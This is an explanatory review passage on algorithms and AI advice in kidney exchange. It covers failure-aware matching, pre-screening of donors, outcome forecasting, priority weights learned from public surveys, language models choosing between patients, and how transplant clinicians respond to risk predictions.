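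With chains, the best plan may also contain fewer transplants. Suppose one altruistic donor can start a chain of five transplants, and a second can give to the third patient in that chain or somebody outside it. The largest plan has six transplants: the full chain plus one from the second donor. An alternative with five stops the first chain after two transplants and has the second donor start a new chain at the third patient. If 40% of proposed transplants fail, the plan with five produces 2.14 transplants on average and the plan with six produces 1.98. If only 20% fail, the larger plan is slightly better. Dickerson and colleagues proved that in large random pools of highly sensitised patients, the expected loss from always choosing the largest plan grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

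They then tested the method on data from 161 of the pilot's match runs, held between October 2010 and November 2014. When every transplant had a 70% chance of failing, failure-aware matching raised the average number of expected transplants per run from 0.52 to 0.67. When a quarter of the transplants had a failure rate between 0 and 20% and the rest had one between 80% and 100%, it raised the average from 0.51 to 1.89.

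The second gain is much larger because the software could pick out the reliable transplants. But the researchers had assigned the failure rates at random and given them to the software, so the test measures how much accurate predictions would help if somebody could make them. The nearest real example Dickerson and colleagues mention is a model by Glorie, which estimates the chance of a positive crossmatch from the patient's sensitisation. They describe its estimates as noisy.

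The 70% figure is also uncertain. It comes from the minority of early offers with a known crossmatch result, which was positive for 16% of all offers and negative for 7%. Ashlagi and Roth report much lower crossmatch failure rates, although crossmatches are only one cause of failure.

An error of this kind may not matter much if all transplants get the same estimate. Dickerson and colleagues ran the software with one failure rate and simulated the outcomes with another. When the true rate was 50%, close to the pilot's later refusal rate of 47%, using any estimate from 40% to 90% gained about 0.16 transplants per run over ordinary matching. When the true rate was 20%, using the same estimates lost about 0.28, because the software avoided three-way cycles that were worth the risk. The estimate mainly needed to be on the same side of one third as the true rate, which a programme could work out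 from its own totals without machine learning.

Individual predictions are harder to defend. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) describes failure-aware matching as very sensitive to failure probabilities, which nobody knows precisely, and proposes planning for a limited number of failures instead. Predictions could also disadvantage sensitised patients, who are already hard to match. If their transplants fail more often, the software will tend to choose other patients.

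Whether matches for sensitised patients fail more often depends on the exchange. Dickerson and colleagues found no link between sensitisation and failure in the pilot's records, but there was one in the Alliance's. They suggest that patients who were easy to match often left the slower pilot for a transplant elsewhere, which made their matches fail too. A failure rate can therefore reflect competition between exchanges as much as the patient or the kidney, and a model trained on one exchange could easily make wrong predictions for another.

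Dickerson and colleagues used the Alliance's pattern to simulate exchanges of different sizes over 24 periods. Failure-aware matching raised the total number of transplants by 0 to 7%, but transplants to highly sensitised patients fell by 15% to 40%. When the researchers tripled the weight of a transplant to a sensitised patient, those transplants rose by 1% to 19% compared with ordinary matching, and the total changed by between −1% and +4%. The extra weight therefore avoids the harm to sensitised patients but gives up much of the gain in total transplants. The researchers also suggest giving all patients the same failure rate, which would still make the software less likely to choose long cycles.

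### Which donors to ask about in advance

A programme may need to change its policy, or even the law, before it can change its matching algorithm. McElfresh and three colleagues therefore looked for a way to reduce failures while leaving the algorithm alone. Their method, in *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening*, chooses a small number of possible transplants for hospitals to review before the match run:

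1. The programme decides how many questions it can ask, for example ten.
2. For each possible transplant, it estimates the chance that the hospital would refuse if asked, the chance that the transplant would go ahead after a yes, and the chance that it would go ahead if nobody asked.
3. The software takes one possible question and simulates the match run twice, once with a yes and once with a no. It works out the expected value of the transplants in each case and averages the two according to how likely each answer is.
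4. It does this for every possible question and keeps the one that raises the expected value most. It then looks for the best question to add to that one, and continues until it has used up the budget.
5. The hospitals answer, the programme removes the transplants they refuse, and the usual algorithm runs. It can still select transplants that nobody asked about.

Choosing one question at a time could miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, but this hardly mattered in a comparison with an exhaustive search on 300 small random pools, with three questions each. The method found a solution within 0.1% of the best one in at least 90% of the pools of each size, and it was never more than 2.8% below the best.

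The method saves clinicians' time by asking only about transplants that could be part of a permitted cycle or chain. A question is most useful when the answer would change which exchanges the algorithm selects.

#### How a question can do harm

More information can make an algorithm that maximises total weight perform worse. The paper proves this with a pool of six pairs, A to F, and three possible cycles. A and B can swap, for a weight of 2. C, D and F can form a three-way cycle with a weight of 3. B, C and E can form another with a weight of 3.5, because one of its transplants has extra priority. Each transplant has a 50% chance of going ahead if the programme doesn't ask the hospital about it. If the programme asks, the hospital refuses half the time, and a transplant it accepts is certain to go ahead.

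With no questions, the algorithm selects the A–B swap and the C–D–F cycle, which have a combined weight of 5. Their expected value is $2 \times \tfrac14 + 3 \times \tfrac18 = \tfrac78$, or 0.875.

Suppose the programme asks whether D's hospital would accept C's donor. If the answer is yes, the algorithm makes the same selection, and the expected value rises to 1.25. If the answer is no, the C–D–F cycle is impossible, and the algorithm chooses the B–C–E cycle over the A–B swap because 3.5 is more than 2. But the B–C–E cycle depends on three uncertain transplants, so its expected value is only 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the swap. The average over the two answers is $27/32$, or 0.84, which is less than the expected value without asking.

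The problem is how the algorithm reacts to the refusal. Failure-aware software would have kept the A–B swap after the refusal, so asking would have done no harm. The researchers proved that under failure-aware matching, extra questions never reduce the expected value, provided the transplants fail independently and asking does not itself make failure more likely.

#### Simulations and real offers

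The researchers tested the method on 324 of the pilot's match runs from 2010 to 2019, using simulated answers and failures. In the more realistic version, hospitals refused about 34% of the transplants they reviewed, and transplants to highly sensitised patients failed much more often than others. Asking hospitals about well-chosen transplants raised the expected value of the match by 47% in the median run, 2% at the tenth percentile and 344% at the ninetieth. Asking about transplants chosen at random produced no gain in the median run and sometimes made the result worse.

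The difference is smaller in real offers. Booker and colleagues studied 2,178 offers. Hospitals had accepted the donor in advance in 1,175 of them and had not screened the donor in the other 1,003.

| | Pre-accepted | Unscreened |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 1,175 | 1,003 |
| Refused | 42% | 52.9% |
| Transplanted | 11.4% | 7.2% |

If pre-screening caused the whole difference in transplants, screening the remaining donors would have added about 42 transplants over the five years, and perhaps more, since each acceptance also helps other patients in the exchange. But pre-screening was not assigned at random. It was optional except for patients with a cPRA of 90% or more, for whom it was compulsory. These patients are more likely to have a positive crossmatch, which would make pre-screening look less effective than it is. Hospitals that screened voluntarily may have been better organised or keener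 on exchange, which would bias the comparison in favour of pre-screening.

The pattern of refusals suggests a real effect. Pre-accepted offers had fewer refusals over the donor's age, body size and medical history, which a clinician can judge from a record in advance. The differences in crossmatch and patient-related refusals were not statistically significant.

Hospitals still refused 42% of the offers involving donors they had already accepted. Some had good reasons, such as a new test result or a transplant from elsewhere. Others may have accepted donors in advance to keep their options open. According to Ashlagi and Roth, the National Kidney Registry fines hospitals that refuse a donor they have pre-accepted. The simulations assumed that hospitals answer honestly, and the simpler version also assumed that every pre-accepted transplant goes ahead. Both assumptions make pre-screening look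 more useful than it has been so far.

### Forecasting a patient's prospects

Durvasula, Srinivasan and Dickerson (2022), in *Forecasting Patient Outcomes in Kidney Exchange*, built a model to help clinicians compare a match offer with what the patient might get by waiting. It uses the characteristics of a new pair and the size of the pool to predict the chance that the patient will get a match before leaving the exchange. It also gives likely ranges for the waiting time and the quality of the kidney if the patient does get a match, with quality measured by the Living Kidney Donor Profile Index.

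The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It learns from records that any exchange already keeps. The researchers tested it in simulations based on about 3,000 pairs and altruistic donors who joined the American pilot between October 2010 and November 2017. They had to generate some of the data artificially, including the patients' weight and the donors' kidney function.

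In a simulated exchange as busy as the pilot and about four years old, the predicted chance of a match was wrong by 16 percentage points on average. For a patient whose true chance was 50%, a typical forecast would have been 34% or 66%. Forecasts this accurate could separate patients with very good prospects from those with very poor ones, but would be little help with a close decision.

The researchers judged the other two predictions, kidney quality and waiting time, by how well the predicted range overlapped with the true one. A perfect score is 1, and they regarded anything above 0.5 as good. Kidney quality scored 0.81. Waiting time scored 0.50, and as low as 0.34 in a smaller exchange of the same age. Waiting time is probably what the clinician most wants to know, since a refusal means the patient waits longer.

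Prediction is difficult partly because the model is trained on records of patients who have left the exchange, and those who leave early are not typical. In one simulation, 32% of the patients who had left by day 1,000 could accept a kidney with the A marker, compared with 24% of new arrivals, because patients with more possible donors had found matches sooner. The model may therefore overestimate the prospects of a new patient who is hard to match. The difference shrinks as the exchange ages and hard-to-match patients leave as well, but a young programme has only the early records to train on.

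No clinician used these forecasts in the study, so the study does not show whether they would improve decisions. The forecasts also depend on the exchange program continuing to work as before. If many hospitals refused more offers because their patients had good forecasts, more planned exchanges would fail and the forecasts would become too optimistic.

### What a model learns from past refusals

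A model that predicts refusals is trained on records of past decisions, which show what clinicians did, whether or not it was best for the patient. This is not a problem when the match run uses the prediction to estimate how likely a cycle is to go ahead, because that depends on the hospital's answer even if the answer is a mistake. But when the same prediction is shown to a clinician as advice, the clinician can mistake hospitals' habit of refusing similar donors for medical evidence against this one.

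Deceased-donor offers give some reason to doubt that refusals are a good standard for a model to learn from. Husain, King and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, followed 280,041 American patients who had received at least one offer. About 30% died or left the waiting list before receiving a kidney. Those who received a deceased donor's kidney had a median of 17 offers over 422 days. These figures do not prove that any particular refusal was wrong, since some of the kidneys were surely unsuitable and some of the patients were too ill. But a model trained to copy the refusals would copy the mistaken ones too.

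*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of AI in deceased-donor allocation, uses national data that list each offer, the hospital's response and the reason for any refusal. Its main analysis excludes 2020 to 2022 because the pandemic disrupted the match runs. The stated reasons let researchers distinguish a refusal due to a positive crossmatch from one due to reluctance to accept older donors, but they don't show what would have happened if the hospital had accepted.

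Predictions in kidney exchange could also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a hospital has often refused donors over 60. Failure-aware software would estimate that those matches were unlikely to go ahead and select them less often. The hospital would then have fewer opportunities to accept an older donor, so the model would receive little new evidence if the hospital's practice had changed. This would disadvantage the hospital's patients, who did not choose its policy and may not know about it.

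Pre-screening has the same weakness. If a model predicts that every transplant to a very sick patient will fail, it will assign little value to asking about that patient's possible donors. The paper that proposed pre-screening warns about this and suggests using the same probabilities for every transplant. That would protect the sick patient but give up the advantage of individual prediction. A programme could also limit the model to causes that clinicians do not control, such as a positive crossmatch, and exclude hospitals' preferences. The model would then predict fewer of the failures, since a third of the refusals in 2014 were about the donor.

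### Pairs that hospitals keep back

The records also leave out patients whom hospitals never registered. Many hospitals first look for swaps among their own patients and send the exchange only the pairs they could not match. Dickerson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that none of the pairs hospitals entered in the American pilot between October 2010 and May 2012 could have found a match within their own hospital.

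This reduces the total number of transplants because easily matched pairs do the most good when they swap with hard-to-match ones. For example, two pairs might each have a group A patient and a group O donor, while two others each have a group O patient and a group A donor, with no antibody problems between pairs. If a hospital swaps the first two pairs with each other, only two patients get a kidney, because neither remaining donor can give to a group O patient. If each of the first two pairs instead swaps with one of the others, all four patients get a kidney.

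A hospital may still have good reasons to act alone. It can arrange an internal swap quickly and knows that its own surgeons will accept both kidneys, while an offer it accepted in the national pilot had an 18% chance of leading to a transplant. Hospitals withhold their easy pairs partly because national offers so often fail, but this leaves a higher share of highly sensitised patients in the national pool, and their positive crossmatches cause more offers to fail.

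Better predictions could weaken this cycle by making the exchange more reliable. Dickerson and colleagues expect that better matching would give hospitals more reason to take part. They see a mandate as the only way to make hospitals register every pair, but doubt that it is politically possible. A mandate would change the pool so much that a model trained on the old records would need retraining.

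## AI advice on which patient should have priority

Outcomes can eventually show whether a prediction that a kidney will last eleven years was right, but they can't show whether a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 70-year-old. If the younger patient lives for another forty years, that confirms a forecast about survival without settling whether years of life should decide who goes first. Someone who thinks waiting time matters more could accept all the medical facts and still disagree with the advice.

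Advice on which patient should have priority is a value judgement, so researchers cannot score it against a known answer the way they do when they measure automation bias. They can only compare it with what people choose, and they must decide whose choices to use.

Most kidney exchange clinicians would not see AI advice on patient priority directly. In Britain and the United States, priorities learned from data would affect a hospital only through the match offers it received. Clinicians who choose from a ranked list of solutions, as in Spain and Italy, would be more likely to see the advice.

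### Learning priorities from people's choices

Committees usually decide how much weight each kind of patient gets. Freedman and colleagues tried to learn the weights from members of the public instead, using two online surveys.

In the first survey, 100 people named characteristics that should or should not affect who gets a kidney. Age had the most support, with 80 responses in favour and 10 against, but the survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its count. Health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, had 53 responses in favour, other health problems had 44, and a patient's dependants had 18.

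The researchers used the top three characteristics to create eight patient profiles. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each should get the only available kidney.

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | How often people chose this patient | Score |
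|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63.3% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two patients. If patient $i$ has score $p_i$ and patient $j$ has score $p_j$, the probability that a randomly chosen person favours patient $i$ is

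$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

For example, the model predicts that a 30-year-old frequent drinker would get priority over a 70-year-old rare drinker 60% of the time when neither has had cancer, because 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070) is about 0.60.

The researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the selection with the highest total score among those that achieve that number. The researchers had only asked people to compare one patient with another, so the answers could not show whether one favored patient should come before two less favored ones. In the six-pair pool used earlier, only one selection gives the maximum of five transplants, so the scores would not change the result.

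In larger pools, the scores made a considerable difference. The researchers simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with and without the scores. About 62% of pairs got a match either way. The match rate was similar for every profile without the scores, but when they were used, patients with the most popular profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the least popular one. The scores almost entirely affected pairs with a group O patient or a group AB donor, who are the hardest to match by blood group.

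The exact scores hardly affected the results, which were almost the same when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. A committee using this method would therefore need to agree on an order of priority, but not on how much more one patient matters than another. Clinicians could read and dispute a list of eight profiles. However, real patients differ in far more ways than the three covered by the profiles. The researchers did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and said that patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say first.

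### When people disagree

A single set of scores hides disagreement. In the example above, the model predicts that 40% of people would favour the older patient, but the software would prioritise the younger one whenever the two were tied.

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers to estimate a range of preferences. The value that a person places on a transplant for a patient with characteristics $x$ is

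$$U = x^\top \beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma).$$

Here $x$ records whether the patient is 30, drinks rarely and has no history of cancer. The three numbers in $\beta$ are the weights the person gives these characteristics, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The survey answers determine the average weights, $\mu$, and how they vary between people, $\Sigma$. Each time a pair joins the exchange, the software draws a new $\beta$ and uses it to weight the transplants that the pair's donor could provide. The draw represents a random member of the surveyed population and does not depend on the donor's own views.

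Freedman judged the results by how highly the matched patients ranked in the sampled preferences, where 1 is the best of the eight profiles. Over 50 simulations, the median rank was 3.24 with varying preferences, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. The number of matches stayed about the same. Some of this improvement is built in, because the software chose the matches using the same sampled preferences that Freedman used to judge them. The improvement would be more convincing if a new group of people preferred the results.

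The method gives minority views some influence, but it makes the outcome harder to explain. A patient may lose a tie because the software happened to draw preferences that put little weight on youth. The programme could tell a clinician this only if it had recorded the draws.

### A model of the clinician's own judgement

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose using the clinician's own values. Their example is a surgeon woken at night to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. An AI would predict what the surgeon would choose if better informed, less confused and free of bias. They would build it as follows:

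1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which patient characteristics should and should not matter.
2. They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers, add characteristics that ethicists have suggested and test the list on new people.
3. The surgeon chooses between hundreds of pairs of patients whose characteristics conflict. For example, one patient might be younger and the other might have more children. The surgeon can also flip a coin.
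4. Machine learning finds the model that best predicts the surgeon's choices.
5. Researchers correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

The last and most ambitious step addresses ignorance, confusion and bias. Researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving people more information and seeing how their choices changed. They would measure confusion by comparing choices between patients who differ in three, six or nine ways. To reduce bias, they would leave out characteristics such as race and religion, then check whether the model still favoured one group because of something related, such as a postcode. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these methods.

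The surgeon would still make the decision. If the model's recommendation matched the surgeon's first choice, the surgeon could be more confident. A different recommendation would give the surgeon a reason to think again or, if there was time, to consult an ethics committee. The model's purpose is to help surgeons apply their own standards, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not claim that it would identify what is morally right.

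Training a model on a surgeon's own choices avoids imposing somebody else's values on the surgeon, but the model's agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. The model will copy any consistent prejudice in those choices, and the surgeon may then take its agreement as confirmation. The correction step could remove the prejudice only if researchers knew to look for it. Disagreement is more informative but ambiguous, because the surgeon may be tired and mistaken, or may know something about the patient that the model does not take into account.

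Critics also worry that people who depend on such a tool will become worse at moral judgement and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the benefits outweigh these risks.

The night-time example does not fit kidney exchange very well, because a clinician reviewing a match offer is deciding for one patient. A tool that compares patients would be more useful to a committee reviewing several possible sets of exchanges. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that researchers could combine the models of many individuals into a group model, though they say it is unclear how best to do this.

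### How people explain their choices

The proposal depends on people having priorities that a model can learn. To examine whether they do, Keswani, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025).

Participants chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. The patients could differ in the years of life they would gain, the hours they would work after the transplant, number of dependants, weight, time on the waiting list and record of serious crimes. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone. The researchers chose these two because people in an earlier study had often changed their minds about them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

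Half of the participants did not simply give a characteristic more weight as it increased. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The weight some participants gave a characteristic also depended on other facts about the patient. For example, two participants thought dependants mattered only if they were young.

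Many earlier models of moral choices cannot represent this reasoning. They are linear, meaning they multiply each characteristic by a fixed weight and add the results. Suppose a surgeon would favour a patient with one child over a childless patient who would live up to five years longer, but sees no difference between one child and two. A linear model trained on choices between parents and childless patients would treat each child as worth five years of life. It would then favour a parent of two over a parent of one who would live four years longer, while the surgeon would favour the parent of one.

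A model made of if-then rules can handle such thresholds, but Keswani and colleagues point out that it would need different rules for each person, and perhaps an unmanageable number of them. A neural network might predict the choices better, but the surgeon would then be getting advice about their own values from a model whose workings they could not inspect.

Four of the 20 participants also changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions. One participant first ruled out working hours, then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. These findings suggest that quick answers to hundreds of pairs could be poor training data, because the person may not yet have thought the questions through. They do not refute the proposal, which aims to predict a person's considered judgement.

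Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight. One participant liked the idea of following a computer's answer to avoid feeling guilty about the decision. The proposal relies on surgeons to question the model, and a surgeon with that attitude would be unlikely to do so.

Twenty interviews are enough to show that some people reason in ways that linear models miss, but too few to establish how common this is. The researchers did not set out to recruit clinicians, who may have more settled views because they have made such decisions before.

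### Language models choosing between patients

Instead of using surveys, clinicians or committees could ask a general-purpose language model which patient should have priority. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on choices that people had made in earlier studies.

The models, which date from 2024 and 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have replaced most of them and may answer differently. Repeats of these kidney tests on the latest models are hard to find.

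#### Where models and people differed

In one test, each model chose 60 times between 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. When only age or drinking differed, the models generally agreed with most people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer.

Another test used the eight profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey. All the models' rankings matched people's for the top two and bottom two profiles, but several models gave drinking more weight than age, while people tended to do the reverse. Some models also based every choice on one characteristic. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

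The models did well when one patient was better in every respect, a kind of case where more than 90% of people typically agree. They often disagreed with the majority on controversial choices. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity.

Some answers also depended on how the researchers asked. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku normally put drinking first, but they put age first when they had no record of the previous questions. Describing the two patients in the opposite order changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual choice in five of the 14 pairs, GPT-4o's in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. A clinician could test for this by asking again with the patients in the opposite order, and should not rely on an answer that changes.

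#### How rarely models were undecided

Across the 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time. The eight models with a reported figure did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This comparison is not entirely fair, because it compares many people with one model asked repeatedly, and a single person might also give the same answer each time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that hospitals would probably use one model repeatedly. If many hospitals used the same model, it would settle a disputed question the same way for all of them.

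Letting the models choose to flip a coin is a better test, because individual people use that option too. People flipped a coin fairly often across the pairs, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney, or that more information was needed, made little difference to most models.

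Flipping a coin is not necessarily wiser than choosing. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests in a Penn State news release (Fetzer, *Who gets the kidney?*, 2026) that people may do it to avoid responsibility. Even so, a clinician who sees only a confident recommendation would not know that people are divided on the question.

#### Training models on people's choices

The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models, training them further on examples of the task. They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices, training the models on each person's first 30 choices and testing them on the last 10.

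| | Correct when a choice was required | Correct with a coin-flip option |
|---|---|---|
| Language models before fine-tuning | 54–58% | 41–46% |
| Language models after fine-tuning | 69–77% | 56–66% |
| Decision tree trained on the same data | 78% | 64% |

No model could have scored 100%, because people disagreed and the models' input did not identify who gave each answer. The decision tree, a series of if-then rules that people can read if it is small enough, did about as well as the best language model. For choices based on only three characteristics, there is therefore little reason to use a language model that clinicians cannot inspect.

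Fine-tuning also made the models flip coins more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped one.

#### The comparison was not with doctors

Fetzer describes the people in the study covered by Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) as research participants with "no specified medical training". The results therefore do not show whether language models disagree with transplant doctors, although the article's headline contrasts the AI's answer with a human doctor's. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question about doctors by measuring values from clinical decisions.

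### Telling people what they value

The adviser that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose would tell surgeons what they themselves would choose after careful thought. Surgeons could not easily check this, so a mistaken model might change their priorities instead of revealing them. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested a simple version of this risk in three online experiments, reported in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They told participants that an AI had assessed their values, but there was no AI and the assessments were random.

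Participants had to choose between a patient who would live longer and one who had more dependants. The researchers measured how often participants chose the patient who would live longer.

In the first experiment, 91 people chose between two patients ten times. They then read an assessment saying that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependants, and made the same ten choices in a different order. The assessment had no detectable effect on their choices (p = 0.30 for life expectancy and 0.54 for dependants). One patient in every pair had no dependants and would live for 20 years, so people may have settled on a simple rule before they saw the assessment.

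The second experiment, with 322 people, presented the assessment before the choices. Participants first answered a questionnaire that an AI could plausibly have used to make its assessment. Some also had to say whether they agreed with the assessment. The third experiment, with 369 people, left out that question and told some participants that the assessment came from a test by "expert psychologists".

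| Assessment that people received | Chose longer life, second experiment | Chose longer life, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| "AI": you favour life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| Same, then asked whether they agreed | 56% | – |
| "AI": you favour dependants | 40% | 42% |
| Same, then asked whether they agreed | 49% | – |
| "Psychologists": you favour life expectancy | – | 60% |
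| "Psychologists": you favour dependants | – | 42% |

In the second experiment, the AI assessments of life expectancy moved choices by 11 percentage points in the expected direction. The results were borderline, with p-values of 0.056 and 0.057 against the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third experiment, the effect was only five percentage points (p = 0.15). It was no larger than the difference between the two groups that received no assessment, so it could easily be chance.

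The psychologists' assessment had a much clearer effect, moving choices by 20 points compared with no assessment (p < 0.001). This was significantly different from the AI version's effect (p = 0.01). Chan and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted psychologists more to understand their values, or may simply have responded to the word "expert". Assessments about dependants had no detectable effect in any experiment, whatever their source.

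People who disagreed with an assessment of their priorities tended to choose against it. Among those told that they favoured patients with dependants, those who disagreed chose the longer-lived patient 81% of the time, compared with 34% for those who agreed. They may have been reacting against the assessment, or they may have known their own priorities and recognised that it was wrong.

These experiments give only weak evidence that a false AI assessment can change people's moral choices. They also did not test a recommendation about a particular patient. A real AI adviser might have more influence, because it would have learned from hundreds of the surgeon's own decisions and would often be right.

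### What lay participants can show about clinicians

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public, which is reasonable when the aim is to decide what the priorities should be. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's young children should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to see its values represented.

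Lay participants are a poor guide to how clinicians would respond to the advice. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Tong and colleagues, which found that kidney specialists prioritise health factors and prefer to leave social ones to policymakers. A specialist might therefore reject advice based on a patient's drinking or dependants even if its reasons were completely clear. Rejecting it would not be under-reliance, because there is no correct answer for the specialist to accept.

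Clinicians also know more about the medical facts relevant to these choices. Someone without medical training may give too much weight to "skin cancer in remission" because the word cancer is alarming, while a doctor would ask about the type and the prognosis. Some differences between lay people's and clinicians' choices could therefore come from medical knowledge rather than values. An experiment could separate the two by giving both groups the same prognosis for each patient.

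Clinicians' experience might make them harder to influence with a false assessment of their values. But they are also responsible for real patients, and might welcome advice that makes the decision feel less of a burden. Researchers could test both possibilities by repeating Chan and colleagues' third experiment with transplant clinicians and adding a group that receives an AI recommendation about which patient to choose.

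## How transplant clinicians respond to predictions about a kidney

Transplant clinicians have received predictions, mostly about deceased-donor offers, in surveys, simulations and the software that American hospitals use every day. The effect of a prediction depends partly on how clinicians would decide without it, and those decisions vary widely.

### How much clinicians disagree without advice

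*Considerable Variability Among Transplant Nephrologists in Judging Deceased Donor Kidney Offers* (Schutter, Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of transplant nephrologists (kidney specialists) in the Netherlands. The researchers invited all 99 active transplant nephrologists to judge six real offers from 2019, and 60 took part. All the donors were at least 50, and the researchers considered their kidneys below ideal quality, for instance because the donor had high blood pressure or reduced kidney function. The nephrologists estimated the risk of death, transplant loss or very poor kidney function within a year, then said whether they would accept the kidney for the patient.

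The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two nephrologists gave the same answer, and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The nephrologists in the survey accepted 40% of the offers, so two of them would agree 52% of the time by chance. Their kappa was 0.13, which means they agreed about 58% of the time.

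Nephrologists disagreed about how risky each transplant was and how much risk to take. Those who accepted a kidney had estimated the risk at 35% on average, and those who declined at 61%, but the two groups' estimates overlapped considerably. Nephrologists at some hospitals readily accepted kidneys when they put the risk between 40% and 60%, while those at one hospital never accepted a kidney when they put it above 35%. A prediction could bring the risk estimates closer together, but it would not settle how much risk is worth taking to get a patient off dialysis.

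Schutter and colleagues chose borderline kidneys, so clinicians probably agree more often across all Dutch offers. But clinicians also differ in practice. *The dynamics of deceased donor kidney transplant decision making* (Green, Dutcher and colleagues, 2025) used on-call records from 15 American transplant centres to link real decisions to the clinicians who made them. Acceptance rates differed significantly between clinicians at the same centre, and even more between centres, according to UNC Charlotte's *Research offers new findings in effort to improve availability of kidneys*.

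The same clinician may also respond differently to the same offer at different times. In July 2022, UNOS researchers sent simulated offers to 57 kidney surgeons and nephrologists, ten a week for two weeks. Two offers in the second week repeated offers from the first, with only the names changed. For each repeated offer, about 20% of the participants changed their answer, in no consistent direction, according to UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices*.

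### What a risk prediction changed

Each Dutch nephrologist in the survey answered the questions, saw a risk calculated by a statistical model, and then answered the same questions again. The model uses 14 facts about the donor, the patient and how the kidney was stored. The researchers had given the nephrologists a short description of the model and a link to the publication.

| Case | Nephrologists' average estimate of risk | Model's prediction | Accepted before seeing it | Accepted after seeing it |
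|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% | 26.3% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 47% | 43% | 47.5% | 50.8% |
| 4 | 46% | 47% | 28.8% | 20.3% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 43% | 55% | 66.1% | 44.6% |

Acceptance changed significantly only in cases 1 and 6, both times in the direction of the model's prediction. In cases 2 and 5 the model was also more optimistic than the nephrologists, but acceptance barely changed. Schutter and colleagues suggest that a risk of 41% or 54% still seemed too high, even to nephrologists who had expected worse.

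The nephrologists changed 13.9% of their decisions. They switched from declining to accepting 21 times and from accepting to declining 27 times, so the acceptance rate fell slightly, from 39.9% to 38.2%. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.13 to 0.19, which means two nephrologists would agree about 62% of the time instead of 58%.

The model may not account for all of the 13.9%, because the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a prediction. Clinicians in the UNOS repeats sometimes changed their minds for no apparent reason, but those repeats came a week apart, while the Dutch nephrologists answered again immediately. Random changes of mind would also be unlikely to produce the large shifts in cases 1 and 6.

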